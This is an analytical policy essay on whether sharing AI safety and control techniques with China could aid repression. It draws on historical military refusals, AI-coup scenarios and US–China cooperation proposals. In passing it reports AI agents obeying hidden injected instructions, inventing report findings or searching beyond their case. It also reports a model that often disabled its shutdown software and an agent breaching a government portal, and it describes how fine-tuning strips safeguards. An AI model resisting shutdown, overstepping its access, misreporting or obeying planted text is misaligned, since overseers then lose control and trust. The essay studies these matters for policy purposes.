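Suppose a system produces 10,000 false alarms per million people every two weeks, and an officer needs half an hour to check each one. That comes to 130,000 hours a year, or full-time work for about 65 officers. If an agent could read the files and correctly dismiss 99% of the false alarms, one officer could check the rest. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that human checking removes much of the speed that makes AI attractive to a ruler. An agent that the police trusted to do most of the checking would restore much of that speed.

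That trust depends partly on solving the problems that safety researchers work on. An AI agent used by police might search records unrelated to its case, invent a finding to complete its report, or obey instructions hidden in the material it reads. CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were far more likely to follow such hidden instructions than agents running on American models.

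The police might use unreliable agents anyway, as they used the faulty platform in Xinjiang. Better control would then spare some people from wrongful suspicion, but it would also make the agents more useful against the people the government wants to find. A fraudster or a dissident could hide a message in a chat log telling the police's AI agent to close the case. Teaching the agent to ignore such messages would work against both.

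## AI soldiers, police and officials that cannot refuse orders

The AI agents that Shanghai's police want to buy would leave arrests to officers, who can refuse to make them. If machines made arrests too, a ruler could have orders carried out without relying on other people. The ruler would have to trust the machines first, so foreign help with controlling AI could strengthen repression most here.

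### Why rulers need other people

A dictator needs other people to arrest a crowd. Police find the organisers, soldiers hold the streets, and clerks process the prisoners. Political scientists treat this as a principal–agent problem, in which the ruler depends on people who have their own interests and know more than the ruler about what they are doing. These subordinates may steal, work slowly, hide bad news, refuse an order or join a coup.

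*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could gradually lose influence to AI, describes two ways that a government's reliance on human soldiers protects the public. A government cannot do too much harm to the families and neighbourhoods its soldiers come from, because the soldiers could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Individual soldiers and whole units can also refuse particular orders.

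Dragu and Gieczewski (2024), in *Strength in Numbers*, model a common kind of disloyalty, which is theft. A ruler gives a security chief a budget B. The chief spends an amount S on protecting the regime and keeps the rest, and the ruler cannot see how much that is. The regime survives with probability αS, where α measures the competence of the security service. If the regime falls, the chief loses a fraction γ of the stolen money. The chief does best by spending

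S = B/2 − (1 − γ)/(2αγ)

or nothing at all, if that number is negative.

Suppose the ruler's whole wealth is 1, the budget is 0.6 and the service is fully competent (α = 1). A chief who would lose everything if the regime fell spends 0.3, which gives the regime a 30% chance of survival. A chief who would lose 80% spends 0.175, and the chance drops to 17.5%. A chief who would lose only 60% spends nothing, and the regime falls. The model doesn't include machines, but a machine with no use for money would spend the full 0.6, which would give the regime a 60% chance.

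Dragu and Gieczewski cite as one example the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, which was the largest in the world relative to population. On 8 October 1989 the minister in charge ordered it to begin mass arrests, but its local offices ignored him.

The problem extends to civilian offices, where officials also have to decide whether to comply with orders. *Functionaries of Repression* (2025) examines officials who repress without violence, for example by keeping groups from protesting lawfully or obstructing voters and candidates.

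### General Xu and the order to enter Beijing

In May 1989, Xu Qinxian commanded the 38th Group Army, an elite Chinese force based about 90 miles from Beijing. On 18 May, while he was in hospital in the capital, his superiors summoned him and ordered him to bring 15,000 troops and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into the city by 20 May to enforce martial law against the protests around Tiananmen Square.

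A six-hour recording of Xu's secret 1990 trial appeared online in late 2025. According to the English transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), Xu told the court that he first asked what "other weapons" meant, and learned that it meant heavy machine guns. He then objected that this was a mass political movement and that the leadership should deal with it mainly by political means. If force was needed, he said, the police should be enough, and the army could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He argued that soldiers know who the enemy is in battle, but in Beijing they would be unable to tell good people from bad. He said that carrying out such a task could make someone a "sinner of history", and that the superiors who had appointed him could also dismiss him.

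Xu nevertheless telephoned the order to his army's political commissar, the Party's representative in the unit. The commissar testified that Xu also said he could not command the operation himself.

The recording complicates Xu's reputation. *Tales of Army Discord Show Tiananmen Square in a New Light* (Jacobs and Buckley) reports that he later told the historian Yang Jisheng, "I'd rather be beheaded than be a criminal in the eyes of history". But *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (Torigian, 2026) notes that fellow officers persuaded Xu the next day to lead the troops after all, and he began giving instructions for the move. He did not know that Yang Shangkun, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, had decided the night before to remove him. In court Xu denied that his objections had amounted to a refusal. He was trying to avoid a heavier sentence and the prosecutors wanted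 to make an example of him, so neither side's account is fully reliable.

The 38th Group Army deployed without him. Crowds stopped it on 20 May, but it returned under a new commander on the night of 3 June and played a major part in the crackdown. Xu went to prison for five years. Another officer, Xu Feng of the 116th Division, resisted less openly. He reportedly pretended his radio was broken and kept his troops in the eastern suburbs, away from the killing.

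One general's refusal alarmed the leadership, but it did not stop the army because the leadership could find another general. The prosecutors read out foreign news reports about Xu and leaflets from the square that called him a "Hero of Democracy", since officers who hear of a refusal learn that they could refuse too. Doubts about whether officers would obey may also have prompted China's renewed requests for nuclear locks.

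Concerns about the army's loyalty have not gone away. In a speech that Torigian quotes, Xi Jinping told officers of the Beijing Military Region that the Party had survived 1989 because the army stayed loyal to it. The New Indian Express' *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the army's newspaper said expelling several top generals had removed a political danger.

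### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

East Germany's leaders had publicly supported the Chinese crackdown, and four months later they faced mass protests of their own. On 8 October the party leader, Erich Honecker, telegraphed his district chiefs to stop any further "riots" before they started. The largest demonstration was due in Leipzig the next evening.

Hertle reconstructs the plan in *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen*. The police expected up to 50,000 demonstrators and assembled a force of about 8,000 from police, Stasi units, soldiers and factory militias. The party sent another 5,000 or so members and officials to argue with the crowd. If a march formed anyway, the force was to split it up, surround the pieces and arrest the ringleaders.

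More than 70,000 people came. At 6.35 p.m. the police chief, Gerhard Straßenburg, got the interior minister's permission to protect his own forces instead of attacking. Helmut Hackenberg, who headed the party's local command, then ordered them to take no action unless the demonstrators did. Hackenberg had also phoned Egon Krenz, the Politburo member responsible for security, to ask whether to break up the march at the railway station. By the time Krenz called back, the march had passed the station.

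Only one militia battalion had arrived at full strength, and five companies had between 40% and 58% of their members. The missing members had stayed at home or joined the demonstrators. A public appeal for calm had also gone out over the radio and in the churches. According to the Los Angeles Times (1989), the conductor Kurt Masur called three senior local Communists to his home that afternoon, and together they agreed on the statement, which promised dialogue.

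It is hard to say how far this was a refusal, because no order to shoot is known to have reached Leipzig that evening. Hertle thinks the unexpected size of the crowd broke the commanders' will to act. But Honecker had told them to prevent the demonstration, and they chose not to use the force needed to stop it. Nine days later his colleagues forced him out, and the Berlin Wall opened in November.

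Armed robots would all have turned up. They would not have had neighbours in the crowd or been swayed by Masur's appeal, and they might have followed a standing instruction to prevent demonstrations and advanced while Hackenberg was still waiting for his call. But the interior ministry was watching live pictures from Leipzig, and the minister himself approved the retreat. His reluctance would have remained even if machines had replaced the people below him.

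### How often refusals decide the outcome

Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008). The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Stephan and Chenoweth estimated that defections by the security forces made nonviolent campaigns 46 times more likely to succeed. That figure makes most sense as a ratio of odds. For example, if 30% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded without defections, about 95% would have succeeded with them.

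The estimate probably exaggerates how much defections contribute to a ruler's fall, because soldiers tend to abandon a ruler they already expect to fall. *Repressive agent defections* presents a formal model in which rulers understand this and use repression to look secure, so that their agents will not defect.

Even widespread defection may not bring down a ruler. Tens of thousands of Syrian soldiers deserted after 2011, but Bashar al-Assad kept a core of loyal units, received help from abroad and stayed in power until December 2024. A ruler needs only enough obedient troops to defeat everyone else. Automating a few units that guard the capital could therefore do more to keep a ruler in power than automating most of the conscript forces.

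### What loyal machines would change

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, starts from the same dependence on people. It discusses AI that could outperform leading experts at military planning and hacking, and control robots that fully replace soldiers, which is far beyond what the systems of 2025 could do. Such AI could be loyal to a single person. A head of state could then seize power without winning over any officers, and afterwards replace even the supporters who had helped.

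Forethought does not expect this loyalty by default, because there would probably be pressure to build machines that follow the law and ethical norms as well as their leaders' instructions. But it describes a scenario in which this loyalty might still arise, where a military buys robot soldiers in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides what they should do when the two conflict, and some of them then follow illegal orders. In an autocracy, the ruler's orders may not conflict with the law at all, because the ruler makes the law.

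Leaders already in power would also gain in less dramatic ways. Many governments have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap and obedient AI officials, a ruler could audit every critic's taxes or examine every application for a public meeting, without relying on clerks who might deliberately lose the file.

Forethought also warns about AI with secret loyalties. The head of an AI laboratory could train its models to serve the army faithfully until the laboratory head gave them different orders. This would threaten a dictator in the same way as a colonel who controls a nuclear weapon. It also makes it awkward to share alignment audits, in which investigators search a model for hidden goals. Foreigners would want a rival to run these audits because a model with a hidden goal might escape everyone's control, but the ruler would also want them because they would expose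 a laboratory that was planning a coup.

AI soldiers, police and officials are only useful to a ruler who can control them. Forethought notes that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned, meaning it plainly has goals its makers did not intend. Rulers would likewise be less likely to replace a palace guard with such AI. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, often disabled its shutdown software in tests, and few rulers would let a model like that control armed drones over their own offices.

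A simple comparison shows how help with control could change the decision. Let r be the chance that soldiers refuse to act in a crisis, and C the damage this would do to the ruler. Let m be the chance that machines fail dangerously, and D the damage from that. Leaving aside cost and foreign wars, the ruler gains by replacing the soldiers when

m × D < r × C

Suppose soldiers would refuse orders 10% of the time, machines would fail 5% of the time, and a machine failure would do three times as much damage as a refusal. If the damage from a refusal is set at 1, the expected loss is 0.15 with machines and 0.10 with soldiers, so the ruler keeps the soldiers. If foreign advice cuts the machines' failure rate to 2%, their expected loss falls to 0.06 and the ruler replaces the soldiers. If it cuts the rate only to 4%, the ruler still prefers soldiers, and any machines the country already has become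 a little safer. Foreign help could therefore have almost no effect on repression for years and then strengthen it quite suddenly.

### Fear of the machines as a restraint

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that dictators have more to fear from AI than they may realise. To take over a democracy, an AI would have to get past courts, a legislature, newspapers and many officials, whereas in a dictatorship it might only have to manipulate one distrustful ruler. Harari gives the example of the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, decide what information reached him.

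Harari imagines a security system that warns a dictator that his defence minister is about to have him killed, and asks for permission to strike first. If the dictator agrees, the system has effectively chosen who may serve in his government. If he refuses and the warning was true, he dies. He can't check the warning with an independent institution, because he has spent his career getting rid of them.

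This is a good reason for a ruler to hesitate, but outside help could weaken it. If foreign experts showed the ruler how to test the security system for deception and shut it down reliably, he could rely on it with less fear. As in the objection about Soviet alerts, the help would make each machine safer and lead the ruler to use more of them, in this case as police and guards.

This restraint has limits, though. A dictator can buy several competing systems, just as dictators have long kept rival secret services to watch each other. Rulers also have much less reason to be careful with a machine whose mistakes fall on a minority than with one that could turn on them, such as an armed guard or an adviser that controls what they know. When the police platform in Xinjiang wrongly flagged Uyghurs, its errors did not threaten anyone in Beijing. Help with control would therefore increase the use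 of AI most in guarding and advising the ruler and least in routine surveillance.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further than Harari and predicts that machine loyalty will turn out to be "no loyalty at all". It argues that autonomous AI cannot be aligned or punished, and that authoritarian governments will soon discover this. If so, helping those governments control their AI would not harm their citizens, but it would not benefit anyone else either. The claim seems too strong. Even the DeepSeek model almost always allowed shutdown when testers explicitly told it to, so its makers and users have some influence over it.

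Disobedient machines would not reliably protect dissidents either. Xu objected because he expected a bloodbath. An AI that ignores its orders has no reason to share that concern, and it could as easily fire on a crowd that the minister wanted to leave alone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that human authority may be safer than unchecked AI even in an adversary's armed forces, because a fully autonomous system may pursue military goals without compassion. It also raises the question of whether military AI can leave room for the kind of human disobedience that has helped to prevent nuclear war. That would require keeping people who might disobey in the chain of command, but a ruler who fears mutiny wants to remove them.

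### The alignment trap

Some people who follow AI safety have concluded that the research itself may lead to tyranny. An essay that set off an online debate called this the alignment trap. It argued that past dictators could not process enough information or find enough loyal people, and that controllable AI would remove both limits. A government and its machines could then act almost as a single organism. Safety research also makes AI easier to sell, which speeds up its development. The essay proposed that researchers consider keeping their safety methods secret, as some already want to do with methods that make AI more capable.

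Several replies objected that AI without such methods would still gather power, but for itself. Others thought secrecy would slow nobody down, because at least one company would build more capable systems as fast as it could anyway. Some of the disagreement was about whether a permanent dictatorship would be better than extinction.

According to another reply, which supported part of the essay's case, almost any technique that could give an AI good values would work even better for making it follow instructions, and whoever runs the project will probably prefer an AI that follows instructions. Researchers trying to build a benevolent AI may therefore supply the method for building an obedient one, much as RLHF worked equally well for Chinese censors.

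The essay treats control as one thing. The most useful reply was that some kinds of safety research affect the concentration of power much more than others. A dictator facing demonstrators gets little help from a method that keeps an agent from breaking into other people's servers, but a great deal from one that makes a robot follow its commander's orders in a riot. Keeping both methods secret would also expose other countries to accidents with a rival's AI and leave fewer people to find mistakes in them.

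### Which design would an autocrat choose?

Two documents from American companies show that a controllable AI need not be fully obedient. Anthropic published a new constitution for its general-access Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. Anthropic observes in it that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and that advanced AI could make this cooperation unnecessary. It therefore wants Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. Claude should judge whether a use of power is legitimate by considering whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold the powerful to account, and whether they are acting openly.

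Claude may openly refuse a task, but it should not lie, sabotage the work, copy itself elsewhere or resist shutdown and retraining. Anthropic ranks safety, by which it means not undermining appropriate human oversight, above the model's other ethical commitments.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). It requires models to accept shutdown, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. An agent that followed these rules would have given up when the Australian Medicare portal blocked it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and plans to revise it before it guides development from 2027.

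Both designs would give foreigners much of the restraint they need, but they differ in how much weight they give to the purposes of the people in control. Microsoft wrote its draft for an American company that answers to courts and customers, and it would be unfair to read it as a plan for a police state. But a dictator could adopt its principle of human control almost unchanged, because a dictator's control is also human control. Claude's constitution, as written, would be much less welcome to a dictator, because under its tests a government that permits no free press, independent courts or competitive elections has a weak claim to legitimacy.

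An autocrat might still want AI systems that refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, because such refusals also protect against coups. The Chinese Communist Party could define any challenge to its rule as illegitimate. Senior officials might even want the systems to require several signatures before acting against a member of the leadership. That would protect them from a ruler who turned on them, but it would do little to protect ordinary protesters.

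A government that received a finished model with Anthropic's refusals could try to train them out. Qi and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, was enough to undo the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Researchers have also removed only the political refusals from a Qwen model, leaving the others in place. A government that received only the training method would not face this obstacle, because it would write its own constitution from the start.

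The developer could keep the model on its own servers, where the recipient can't retrain it. But a government that fears a foreign kill switch in its bombs is unlikely to run its army on a model hosted in a rival country. The developer could also try to build refusals that no later training removes. Such a model would resist correction by the people in charge of it, which safety researchers are trying to prevent, and nobody could easily fix it if its judgement were wrong.

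Xu behaved much as Anthropic wants Claude to behave. He stated his objection, offered his superiors the chance to replace him, and did not obstruct the troops. They replaced him, but they had to find a willing general, and news of his refusal reached the students in the square. If an AI model refused, retraining could change every copy at once, and people outside the laboratory might never learn of the refusal.

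## Proposals to share some safety techniques and withhold others

Most American proposals for working with China on AI safety would share some techniques and withhold others, usually based on whether sharing them would make Chinese AI more capable or expose American secrets. Few account for how useful the techniques would be to the Chinese police, and doing so changes the decision on some of them.

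### Four areas and four risks

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, give the most detailed sorting. They consider four areas of work:

- verification, or methods for checking claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it
- protocols, or written procedures and standards
- infrastructure, such as shared computers and software for safety research
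- evaluations, or tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves

For each area they ask whether cooperation would advance the most capable AI anywhere, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm. Their ratings are:

| Area | Advances the frontier | Advances the rival | Exposes secrets | Allows harmful acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
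| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Protocols are the most suitable to share because they mostly contain what everyone already knows. Verification is nearly as suitable, since it checks a claim about a system without improving the system, and the parties can agree in advance what to check. Bucknall and colleagues compare verification to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft observe their territory with sensors of a fixed resolution. But an inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also see how its owner guards it. A partner who helps write the checking software could hide a flaw in it and use that to cheat later. Publishing the code and paying people to find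 flaws would make this harder.

Shared computers are riskier because people can use them for almost anything, including training dangerous systems, although the other partners have some chance of noticing. Evaluations are risky because testers have to get a model to perform as well as it can to learn how much harm it could do, and the techniques they use also work outside the test. Telling a model to "think step by step", for example, improved its results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. Tests for biological or cyber weapons also draw on knowledge that governments keep secret.

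The four risks do not include repression inside the recipient country. Bucknall and colleagues aimed to list objections that rival governments might raise, and they don't claim that the list is complete. Still, they mention that existing guidance for academics already covers the political environment in a foreign partner's country, so including repression would not have been strange.

Accounting for repression would have complicated the ratings. The verification category includes marking AI-generated pictures and text so that software can recognise them. If the mark also contained an account number, the police could trace a satirical video to the person who made it. Protocols get the best rating on every risk, but China's national standard for chatbots is also a protocol, and it specifies which political content companies should keep out.

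### What the other proposals would share

A 2025 RAND commentary recommends mostly avoiding technical subjects with China and instead discussing risk management, incident reporting, how to run a government safety institute, and the "red lines" at which a model's abilities or behaviour should cause alarm. It mentions that RLHF can instil Party ideology, which bears on repression, but its main worry is that the United States could lose its technological lead. For example, a test of hacking ability could be used to train a model to hack better. Research into how models work internally has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese companies that are short of advanced chips.

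RAND accepts that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of this on their own, but thinks that a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, largely because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. That strengthens RAND's case for protecting a military or commercial lead, but people living under a police state gain little if a better censorship tool arrives six months later.

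In their Foreign Affairs essay *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, Knight and Singer (2026) are more willing to discuss techniques. They would share ways of organising red teams, which attack a model's safety controls to find weaknesses, but not the specific attacks. They would also discuss how to run laboratory studies in which people of varying skill try harmless stand-ins for dangerous biology with a model's help. They would share safeguards that sit outside the model, such as content filters and limits on use, but rule out anything that requires access to its inner workings.

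This protects trade secrets but is a poor way to avoid helping repression, because Chinese chatbot services rely heavily on outside filters to block political answers. Knight and Singer note that the Chinese government has historically put "content security" first, but they don't connect this with the filters they would discuss. They want safeguards that better distinguish legitimate requests from dangerous ones, so that fewer biodefence researchers get refusals. As Ball and Hackemann point out, more accurate classifiers also make censorship more effective. A filter that blocks every mention of 4 June 1989 also blocks harmless questions, such as what the weather was like that day, while a better one would block only mentions of the massacre. Chinese companies already have years of practice with filters, though, so a general conversation might not teach them much.

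Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, suggests comparing how much a technique improves a model's safety with how much it improves its capabilities. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), he writes that if a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. This is a sensible way to think about competition, but it doesn't measure the effect on repression, because a technique could pass this test easily and also make a model's political refusals twice as hard to break.

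*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), from the Brookings Institution, another think tank, proposes the broadest of the official exchanges. The two governments would exchange methods of testing, alignment and containment, including strategies for making public models do what their users intend. When the user is a police force, this is positive control. MacCarthy and Schonander do not discuss domestic repression.

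Others would share alignment methods with everyone. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), no state has an interest in a rival losing control of superintelligent AI, so every state has an incentive to share solutions to alignment, as the United States shared information about PALs. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that governments publish their alignment code, training procedures and tests, and keep private whatever makes AI more capable. If a method improves both alignment and capability, governments would try to remove the details that help with capability, and sometimes accept a small loss.

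The post is unusual in claiming that publication would also reduce AI-enabled authoritarianism. It acknowledges that AI could free dictators from relying on human enforcers, and perhaps also from needing workers to produce wealth and from needing large numbers of trustworthy informers. But published alignment methods might help make AI reliable enough to replace these people. The post relies on public oversight to prevent abuse, and expects democratic institutions to force state agencies to be open, since they won't volunteer. This might restrain the American government, but China has no independent legislature or courts that could force its agencies to be open.

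### What a security ministry could do with each technique

Sharing a technique with China's safety researchers could also mean sharing it with the police. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the Ministry of State Security, the Ministry of Public Security (the police) and the army among the Chinese bodies with a role in AI governance. Knight and Singer hope to involve experts close to the government, including some at Tsinghua University. Tsinghua helped draft the national chatbot standard with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

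The table below adds what the proposals leave out. Its last column separates published judgements from inferences about how the technique could be used.

| Technique | Negative control (no action without a valid order) | Positive control (action when ordered) | Use to a security ministry | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Helps operators find and fix unordered actions | Little | Learning who asks forbidden questions, if "incident" covers speech | Safety use: Bucknall and colleagues. Rest: inference |
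| Verification of claims | Lets outsiders check promised limits | Little | Checking that companies trained on approved text | Safety use: Bucknall and colleagues. Rest: inference |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Show when a model needs tighter limits | Can guide training for the tested ability | Building better hacking tools | Use in training: RAND. Police use: inference |
| Securing model weights | Keeps thieves from running or altering a model | Keeps the owner's version in use | Preventing leaks and the removal of political refusals | Safety use: Bucknall and colleagues. Rest: inference |
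| Shutdown and containment | Stops an agent or limits its reach | Some, because "stop" is an order | Making police agents safe enough to use widely | Safety use of containment: MacCarthy and Schonander. Rest: inference |
| Interpretability | May expose hidden goals | May show how to remove refusals | Finding disloyal models, or the people who trained them | Safety use: RAND. Rest: inference |
| Alignment training | Teaches a model to stay within limits | Teaches it to follow its owner | Censorship, propaganda and obedient enforcers | Censorship and propaganda: Ball and Hackemann. Enforcers: inference |

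Incident reporting is the easiest safety technique to share. A useful report on the Medicare breach would explain what the agent did, which system it entered and how the system's owner found out, none of which helps a government repress people. According to RAND, all three of China's AI regulations already required some kind of incident reporting by January 2025, so American officials might learn more from an exchange than Chinese officials would.

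The risk comes from how the two countries define an incident. Bucknall and colleagues want a common definition and rules about who must be told what. If the definition covered harmful content in general, a Chinese company might have to report a chatbot that described the Tiananmen killings, and perhaps the user who asked. Limiting the definition to systems acting outside their instructions, and leaving users' names out of reports, would avoid this. The same limits could apply to the incident channel that the two governments agreed to create in September 2026, which Lee (2026) describes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*.

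Verification methods may one day make it possible to prove whether a developer trained a model on a particular set of documents. This would help censors, because the Chinese standard specifies which sources companies should reject. But these methods are mainly for parties that cannot force each other to allow inspections. The Cyberspace Administration of China can demand a Chinese company's files, so cryptographic proof would add little to its power. The methods are also immature. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) identifies several unsolved technical obstacles to countries proving to each other how their AI systems behave.

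Whether sharing a dangerous-capability test could aid repression depends mostly on what the test measures. Security services break into dissidents' phones, and developers could use a hacking test to check whether their hacking model is improving. Propagandists could use persuasion tests in the same way. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen has no obvious use against demonstrators. China already runs its own tests. Knight and Singer report that the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab evaluated 18 language models in seven areas of risk in July 2025 and found biological and chemical risks in most of them. American advice on the biological tests could improve this work with almost no harm to Chinese citizens.

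Securing a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, is probably the closest AI equivalent of a nuclear lock. A thief who copies the weights can run the model and train away its safeguards. Bucknall and colleagues think rivals could develop common standards for protecting weights while keeping their own defences secret, as countries have done with encryption. This would help a ruler much as a nuclear lock does, by protecting against theft and disloyal insiders.

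Some of the hardware protections for a model can also keep people from altering it. Researchers removed the political refusals from a Qwen model that anyone can download, but users could no longer make such changes if their phones and computers ran only the official version. A government would have to control the devices as well as the model, though China already has a great deal of control over what companies sell there.

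Shutdown methods make a model stop when ordered to, while containment limits the files, networks and tools it can reach. Good containment would have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Medicare portal, and blocking an agent from foreign servers does not make it better at finding dissidents. MacCarthy and Schonander would also discuss how to "harden attack surfaces", or close off ways for outsiders to interfere with a system. Hardening is more useful to the police than shutdown or containment, because it would make their agents harder to fool with hidden instructions.

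Interpretability means reading a model's internal workings to find out why it behaves as it does. It could expose a model that only appears to accept its limits. It could also help engineers find and remove whatever makes a model refuse to draw up a list of protesters. The Qwen researchers changed the model's refusals by adjusting its internal activity, which suggests that a government could do the same for its own purposes. Knight and Singer would withhold these methods for commercial reasons, and concern about repression is another reason to withhold them.

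Alignment training is the safety technique most directly useful to a censor, but withholding the basic methods would achieve nothing because they are public and Chinese companies already use them. Withholding improvements in reliability could make a difference. Ball and Hackemann describe the changes that alignment training makes as fairly shallow, because later training or a clever prompt can undo them, and this weakness helps users get around censorship. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls for more robust methods, particularly for situations that put an AI system under pressure to get around its rules, so that countries can trust foreign AI to respect their sovereignty. The same methods could give a ruler police robots that keep following orders when a crowd pleads with them.

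### Where the simple rule breaks down

Based on the table, one possible rule is to share techniques that prevent an AI from acting without orders and withhold techniques that make it obey. This rule gives sensible results in some cases. It would allow sharing incident reports, pathogen tests and barriers that keep agents off foreign networks, but not a method whose only purpose is to make a robot carry out attacks it would otherwise refuse.

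Separating techniques to share from techniques to withhold fails for much of alignment training because a limit on an AI system is often an instruction like any other. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, almost always allowed shutdown when testers explicitly told it to, but often disabled the shutdown software otherwise. Training it to follow instructions more reliably could make it safer, but would probably also make it more likely to obey a police officer who told it to find the organisers of a strike.

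A refusal can look like a malfunction. If an interior minister orders a robot to clear protesters from a square and it doesn't move, engineers may treat its disobedience as a bug. An audit that looks for any difference between what the owner wants and what the model will do could find a plan to escape or an unwillingness to shoot, but the method gives engineers no way to determine which of these they should correct.

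Access control poses a different problem. It would be shared under the rule, but it also protects a ruler from mutineers, as a nuclear lock does. An official applying the rule should at least know that access control favours whoever holds the codes.

A better test for sharing a technique is how narrowly it targets the danger. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers using computer hardware to enforce international rules on AI, takes a similar approach to safety norms. It concentrates on loss of control, which more states want to avoid, and leaves out bias and misinformation, on which they disagree. It acknowledges that even "loss of control" is somewhat vague.

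Under a narrow test, American officials could share safety work that is hard to repurpose. For example, they could share a set of pathogen requests that every model should refuse, but would withhold a general method for making any refusal unbreakable. They could also explain how to keep an agent off outside networks without explaining how to make it obey in all circumstances.

The general methods may be the ones that matter most for safety. A list of forbidden requests does not stop an agent from hiding its actions from its operators. A method that did would probably make AI more trustworthy for every owner, including a dictator. Sharing it may still be justified if the danger of losing control of AI is great enough, but it could harm the dictator's subjects.

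### Safer AI in more places

Even a narrow technique could increase repression by making people more willing to use AI. RAND compares safety techniques to seatbelts and brakes, which might help Chinese organisations to "drive faster and more dangerously". If AI were more trustworthy, they would use it in more military and civilian systems where failure is serious. This could make China a stronger competitor, put safer but still unreliable systems into weapons, or lead to accidents that spread beyond China. RAND thinks even non-technical cooperation could sometimes have this effect.

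The worry has some theoretical support. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a 2022 model of a technology race in which investing in safety can raise total risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. The model is about races between developers, and a police ministry has no competitor in its own country, but better safety could still lead it to adopt agents sooner.

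Sharing techniques that reveal a problem should strengthen repression less than sharing techniques that fix one. If a test shows that a police AI agent invents evidence or disables its shutdown software, the ministry has a reason to delay using it. That reason disappears if a foreign expert explains how to correct the fault. Sharing tests and incident reports may therefore slow the use of AI at first, although Chinese engineers would presumably use the results to look for their own corrections. This gives some support to RAND's preference for incident reporting, though RAND's main concern was technology leaking to China.

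### Conditions, audits and published standards

Before sharing a technique, the United States could ask China to promise to keep it away from the police. Nobody could enforce that promise for an idea, because the Chinese government could not unlearn it. Conditions would work better for continuing help that the United States could stop, such as regular updates to a set of tests or time on a shared computer. Bucknall and colleagues expect partners to have a better chance of spotting misuse on shared computers. But Chinese engineers could learn a method there and apply it on police computers, where the Americans would not see it.

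Several supporters of cooperation oppose bargaining over it. Sheehan thinks a country that improves safety as a half-hearted concession won't do it well, and MacCarthy and Schonander want an exchange in which neither side demands anything in return. They mainly have in mind Chinese demands for American chips, but their objection would also apply to demands about human rights.

Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, give another reason to avoid such a demand. They want the United States to reassure Chinese leaders that it does not mean to destabilise their authority. If those leaders thought American AI threatened the Party's rule, they might cut corners on safety to catch up. A condition about policing could look like such a threat. Brundage and Werner may be right about how the Party would react, but their advice makes safety depend partly on foreign acceptance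 of the Party's rule. They also reject sharing all safety work while competing on all capabilities, because safety and capabilities are too closely connected.

Auditors with enough access could see how the recipient was using a shared technique. Amodei proposes that AI companies give outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees, so that they can check safety practices and report incidents. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Evaluators in a Chinese laboratory might notice engineers adapting a shared technique for the police. But the Chinese government is unlikely to give foreigners that access, and evaluators it chose would have little freedom to report what they found. Amodei's first essay calls for coordination with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible".

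Outsiders can still test publicly available models, for example with the standard censorship tests that Ball and Hackemann propose. Researchers could try the same political questions and jailbreaks on Chinese models before and after an exchange of safety techniques. If refusals became more common or harder to break, that would be a reason to review what the Americans were sharing, though not proof that the exchange was responsible. The method would miss police systems, because nobody outside Shanghai's police can query their AI agents.

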